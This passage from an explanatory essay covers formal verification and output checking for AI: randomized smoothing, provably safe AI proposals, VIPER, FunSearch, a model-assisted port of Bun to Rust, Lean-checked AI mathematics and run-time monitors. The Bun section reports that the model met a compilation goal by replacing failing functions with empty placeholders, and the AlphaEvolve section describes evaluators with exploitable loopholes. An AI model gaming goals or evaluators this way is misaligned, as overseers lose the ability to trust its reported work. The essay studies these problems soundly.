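Nobody can try all possible noise, so *p* has to be estimated from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the label "cat", then by the rule of three *p* is above 0.997 with 95% confidence. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.997) is about 2.75, so with σ = 0.5 and colour values from 0 to 1, no change smaller than about 1.37 can alter the majority label. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence.

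Smoothing requires only running the network, so it works for any design and for networks far too large for the tools in the competition. On photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of up to 0.5. That allows a change of half the range to a single colour value, or a third of one step out of 255 to each of the 150,528 values in a typical picture. More noise allows larger changes but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The specification is still that small changes should not matter, so smoothing does not help to define a pedestrian.

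### Plans for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that people can control AI far more capable than themselves only if it provably meets requirements that people have set. They are optimistic mainly because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An AI system could write a program along with a proof that it meets the requirements, and a simple checker could verify the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. They want AI to turn what large networks have learned into ordinary code first, since they don't expect to prove much about the networks directly. They also want chips that run only code that comes with the required proofs.

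*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general scheme. It requires a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The world model can be any mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it won't.

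Proving that a network keeps a physical system within its limits is realistic where people already have good equations for that system. In one set of tasks in the 2026 competition, networks choose settings for an electricity grid, where the equations for power flow are well known. The verifier has to prove that the network's choices never violate limits, such as the capacity of a line, by more than a set tolerance. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 tasks, though Ladner and colleagues note that the variations in demand do not exactly follow physical laws.

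In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that most of the harms people fear from advanced AI have no such equations. Supporters of formal verification have suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous pathogens. Dickson replies that nobody can calculate from a DNA sequence what the resulting organism would do in a human body, and that even if a model could do this, nobody could measure the world precisely enough to use it. Other harms are even harder to specify, such as misleading someone, because whether a message misleads depends on what the person already believes.

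One reply is to prove something simpler. A synthesis machine could refuse every sequence not on an approved list. This is a property of its code, so proving it requires no theory of biology. But people still have to decide what goes on the list, and a strict one would block much legitimate research. Another reply is that a model can be useful without predicting exactly what will happen. Engineers design bridges for loads heavier than any they expect, and Dalrymple and colleagues likewise allow for models that are cautious and express uncertainty. This approach works for a bridge because engineers know roughly what can damage it. It is less convincing for a system that might cause harm in ways its designers did not consider.

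Supporters also expect AI to greatly reduce the work of producing proofs, so the 20 person-years spent on seL4 may be a poor guide to the effort future proofs will need. Vibecheck is some evidence that AI already speeds up work on verification tools. But making proofs easier to produce does not make a model of the world more accurate. If a proof puts the chance of harm at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model leaves out something important, the total risk could still be about one in 1,000. Lowering that risk requires improving the model, which takes observations and experiments.

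The proposals are therefore strongest when the requirement concerns the computer itself. An operating system with a proof like seL4's can stop an AI system from reading files without permission, provided the hardware works as the proof assumes. It can't control what people do after reading the AI system's answers, so managing that risk still requires testing the AI system and supervising its use.

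## Turning learned skill into explicit code, and checking outputs

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code before anyone tries to prove how that code behaves. One way is to copy the network's behaviour into a program that people can analyse, and another is to have a language model write programs directly. People can also leave the network as it is and check each answer, or put written limits on what it can do.

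| Approach | What people have to trust | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a network into a decision tree | The proof about the tree, and the equations it assumes | Some performance, and direct use of images or sound |
| Search for programs with a language model | The program that scores the candidates | Tasks that no program can score |
| Have a language model write the software | Tests, a compiler or a proof, and the parts that people read | An author who knows why each line is there |
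| Check each answer | The checker | An answer, whenever the check fails |
| Put a monitor around a network | The monitor, its sensors and the fallback | Some performance, whenever the fallback takes over |

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in an action. Each question compares one number with a threshold, such as whether a ball is less than 12 units from the left wall. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe VIPER, a method for copying a network's behaviour into such a tree. It starts with a network that already does the task well:

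1. The network plays, and VIPER records each situation and the move the network chose.
2. VIPER fits a tree to these examples.
3. The tree plays, and VIPER records the situations it gets into, along with the move the network would have chosen in each.
4. VIPER adds these to the examples and fits a new tree.
5. After many rounds of steps 3 and 4, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

Step 3 is needed because the tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network never got into, so the first set of examples doesn't show how to recover from them. VIPER also gives more weight to examples where a wrong move would do more harm. In the video game Pong, almost any move will do while the ball is far away, but when the ball is about to arrive, one wrong move can lose the point. With this weighting, a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final moves) got a perfect score, while an older method that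 treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967 nodes.

The proof concerns a simpler game, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. A decision tree with 31 nodes played this game perfectly in tests. A general-purpose solver then found that the tree could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not lose from that start, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault, though Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other faults in the network.

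They fixed the tree by adding one question at the top, which leads to a safer move in that region. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps, so the same argument applies again. The proof assumes frictionless motion and a minimum vertical speed.

They could not prove the same for the original Pong, because they had no equations for how the game behaves. They could still calculate, in about three seconds per situation, how far the inputs can change without changing the tree's move. For a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and ran out of time after an hour in the fifth. The tree received the positions and speeds as numbers, not as an image. If a second network has to find the ball in the picture, the proof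 about the tree doesn't cover that network's mistakes.

Harder tasks need larger trees. To control a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, VIPER built a tree with 9,757 nodes. It scored 4,014, only 4% below the network's 4,189, but the researchers proved nothing about how this tree behaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through such deep trees by hand, even though every rule is explicit. The trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees were not the best possible for their size.

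A tree also inherits its teacher's weaknesses. In another task, where a cart has to balance a pole, both the network and its tree got perfect scores. But neither was stable. They did not reliably bring the pole back to rest, because the score only required them to keep it from falling. To get a tree that was provably stable near the upright position, Bastani and colleagues had to train it to copy a conventional controller based on equations.

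### Searching for a program

VIPER needs a network that can already do the task, but Google DeepMind's FunSearch needs only a way to score programs. In FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024), a language model proposes code, a computer runs and scores it, and the best versions go back into the model's prompt.

One of its results concerns lists of digits that can each be 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. For example, 00, 11 and 22 form a line. A cap set is a collection of lists in which no three form a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. There are 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 lists of eight digits, which makes far too many collections to try them all.

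A simplified version of the hand-written part looks like this:

```
from itertools import product

def third(u, v):
    return tuple((-a - b) % 3 for a, b in zip(u, v))

def build(n, priority):
    chosen = set()
    lists = product(range(3), repeat=n)
    for v in sorted(lists, key=priority, reverse=True):
        if not any(third(u, v) in chosen for u in chosen):
            chosen.add(v)
    return chosen
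```

The program goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model writes only `priority`, the function that determines the order. If that function gives every list the same priority, `build` keeps exactly the lists without a 2. For eight digits, there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 of these, so the starting score is 256.

FunSearch then puts some of the better versions of `priority` into a prompt, and the language model writes a new one. The computer runs `build` with it and counts the lists in the result. It discards functions that crash or take too long, and stores the others with their scores for use in later prompts. After very many attempts, FunSearch found a function that produced 512 lists, compared with the previous record of 496.

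Readers can accept this result without trusting the language model. The 512 lists form 130,816 pairs, and a computer can confirm almost instantly that no pair has its third list in the collection. The search doesn't show that 512 is the maximum. The winning functions are also short enough to read. The researchers noticed a symmetry in a function for a related problem and used it to find a better solution.

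AlphaEvolve, a later system from the same company, can change much larger programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, and only the highest-ranked correct programs return to the database. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that uses a similar method and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

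Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated at first. Suppose an evaluator rewards arrangements of many points with few different distances between them, and rounds each distance to three decimal places. A program could get an excellent score without solving the problem by putting all the points within a ten-thousandth of a unit of each other, so that every distance rounds to zero. A search that tries many programs is likely to find such a loophole.

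### Porting Bun in 11 days

Most software has no single score, but it often has tests. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a language model to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days in May and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so this isn't an independent account. Willison (2026) provides some outside evidence that people are using the result. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun.

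The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner and the model first wrote a guide to translating common patterns. About 64 copies of the model then worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong. When all the files were translated, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies then worked through.

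Bun's tests were written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and says he skipped or deleted no tests.

The new version still had 19 known regressions, faults that the old version did not have. In one, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. The translation used a kind of Rust assertion that the compiler leaves out of the version users receive, so that version no longer added the file. Debug builds, which keep the assertion, worked correctly. In another, a placeholder number reduced the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

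Passing all 60,624 tests shows that the port of Bun reproduces the behaviour they cover, and the regressions were in behaviour they missed. The rule of three doesn't apply to this result, because people chose the tests and the model kept changing the code until it passed them. If the tests were a random sample of how people use Bun, the rule would put the failure rate below about 1 in 20,000.

The compiler provides a different kind of evidence by rejecting ordinary Rust code that could use memory after releasing it or release it twice, faults that had been common in Bun. This works much like a proof of one property, except in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is partly responsible for preventing such faults. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in these blocks. Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs reproducible in the old one.

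The port added 1,009,272 lines of code, which would take one person more than a year to review at 400 lines an hour, 40 hours a week. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original but relied heavily on the model's reviews. These caught faults, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. But copies of the same model wrote and reviewed the code, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even programs written by different people often fail on the same inputs.

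The model also sometimes met a goal without doing the work. When the task was to get every part to compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed this and changed the reviewers' instructions.

Porting a program suits this method unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do and already has tests. When a model writes a new payroll system, there is no old program to compare it with and there are no existing tests. If the model also writes the tests, it may make the same mistake in them as in the code.

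### Code that comes with a proof

A language model can also write a proof that its code meets a specification. The user then has to read only the specification, which is often much shorter than the code.

VERINA, a 2025 benchmark by Ye and colleagues, tests models on 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. In the first published results, with one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, an accurate and complete specification for 51.0%, and a valid proof for only 3.6%.

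*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models the specification, so they had to write only the code and the proof. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny but only 27% in Lean, partly because an automatic solver handles most proof steps in Dafny, while in Lean the model has to write more of them itself. The tasks also differed between languages.

These scores come from models more than a year old, and the 3.6% figure in particular is no guide to what current models can do. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an unreleased model had taken about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, putting the solution into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. This used the same language and the same kind of checking, although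 the proof was about mathematics rather than software.

The 51.0% for specifications is harder to raise by checking, because a proof checker rejects a bad proof but accepts a correct proof that a program meets the wrong specification. Suppose a specification for sorting requires only that each item in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. To rule this out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

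### Answers that are cheap to check

As in the example of colouring points red and blue, a sorting program can return evidence with its answer, in this case each item's original position. A checker confirms that the items are in order, that each matches the input item at its original position, and that every position appears exactly once. Checking takes modestly less work than sorting. For a million items, sorting takes roughly 20 million comparisons, while checking the order takes 999,999.

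Checking a factorization takes far less computation than finding one. In 2020, researchers found the two prime factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit number, in a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Multiplying the factors takes a tiny fraction of a second, and a quick test confirms that each is prime.

Easy checking also makes an unreliable system useful. If a network finds the right factors in only one attempt out of a hundred, the user can check each attempt and keep the correct one.

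### Mathematics checked in Lean

Mathematical proofs are usually much harder to find than to check, but checking one can still take experts months. Lean automates the checking once somebody has written the proof in its language. The research organisation Epoch AI calls this formalisation "essentially an entirely separate project" from finding the proof.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its model Astra, each with a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean could not have detected this because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether its ideas are new.

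On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest by reading them.

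OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint reported that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct problems, including some in proofs, statements and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

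Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These would help readers judge how far to trust the model's results that have no Lean proof. If the model often produces convincing arguments for false statements, a manuscript that nobody has checked deserves much less confidence. The failures don't affect whether a result with a Lean proof is correct.

Even a valid Lean proof covers only the statement written in Lean. Someone has to check that this statement, including every definition it uses, matches what the paper claims to prove. The definitions can differ from ordinary usage. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a theorem that uses this subtraction may look familiar but mean something else.

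The Navier–Stokes result shows that this can matter in practice. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the problem may well be solved, but the Lean proof is no evidence that the argument in the paper is right.

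Checking also requires access to the output. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, so until others can check it, they have to rely on OpenAI's claim and the committee's eventual judgement.

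### Handing control to a simple fallback

A person can't check a self-driving car's steering in time, but a hand-written monitor can check each action just before the car carries it out. The FAA has studied this approach, called run-time assurance, for aircraft. *Categorizing methods for integrating machine learning with executable specifications* (Harel, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for cars. In it, a verified safety controller continuously works out a safe action while the learned controller drives, and a third controller switches between them when necessary.

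One of the rules they mention is that a car must keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. A simple version of that distance is

*X* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the delay before it starts braking and *b* is how hard it can brake. The vehicle ahead is moving at speed *u* and can brake no harder than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the vehicle ahead covers if it brakes as hard as possible.

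Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the delay is 0.5 seconds, the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the vehicle ahead can brake at 8. Then *X* is 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres.

Ten times a second, the learned controller proposes an action. The monitor calculates the smallest gap that action could leave a tenth of a second later, assuming the vehicle ahead starts braking hard. If that gap would still give the car enough room to stop at the new speeds, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback brakes. The car starts with enough room to stop, and the monitor allows only actions that preserve that room, so the car never hits the vehicle ahead. This argument has the same form as the proof about the parity program and doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

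The monitor's check depends on the numbers it assumes. If worn tyres reduce the car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of 71.25 metres, more than twice the distance the monitor enforces. The monitor also needs the true distance to the vehicle ahead. If a network estimates that distance from camera images, its errors can cause the monitor to accept an unsafe gap, so engineers prefer an independent measurement such as radar.

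The rule prevents only one kind of crash. A car that obeys it can still run a red light, and sudden braking can cause the vehicle behind to hit it. If other drivers keep moving into the gap, the fallback may also brake so often that the car becomes slow and unpleasant to ride in. Some machines have no simple safe action. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must fly it well enough to reach a safe state.

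### Diagnoses and translations

The tumour scan has no check equivalent to multiplying two factors together. A network can mark where it detects a tumour, so that a radiologist can look there first. But if it finds no tumour, the radiologist has to search the whole scan to confirm that, which is the work the network was meant to save. A missed cancer is also usually more dangerous than a false alarm.

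Translation has a similar problem. Someone who can't read the target language might check a translation by having a program translate it back and comparing the result with the original. But the German sentence "Ich habe einen Kater" can mean either "I have a tomcat" or "I have a hangover". If a program chooses "tomcat" when the speaker meant "hangover", translating the English back gives the original sentence, so the comparison misses the error. A bilingual reader who knows the context would notice, but could probably have translated the sentence in about the same time.

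A program can still check part of the output in such tasks. It can confirm that a translation has kept every number and name, or that a recommended dose is below the legal maximum. These checks prevent some serious errors with little effort, but a translation can keep every number and still reverse the meaning of a contract, and a permitted dose can be of the wrong drug. For errors that these checks miss, people have to rely on tests of how often the system is wrong.
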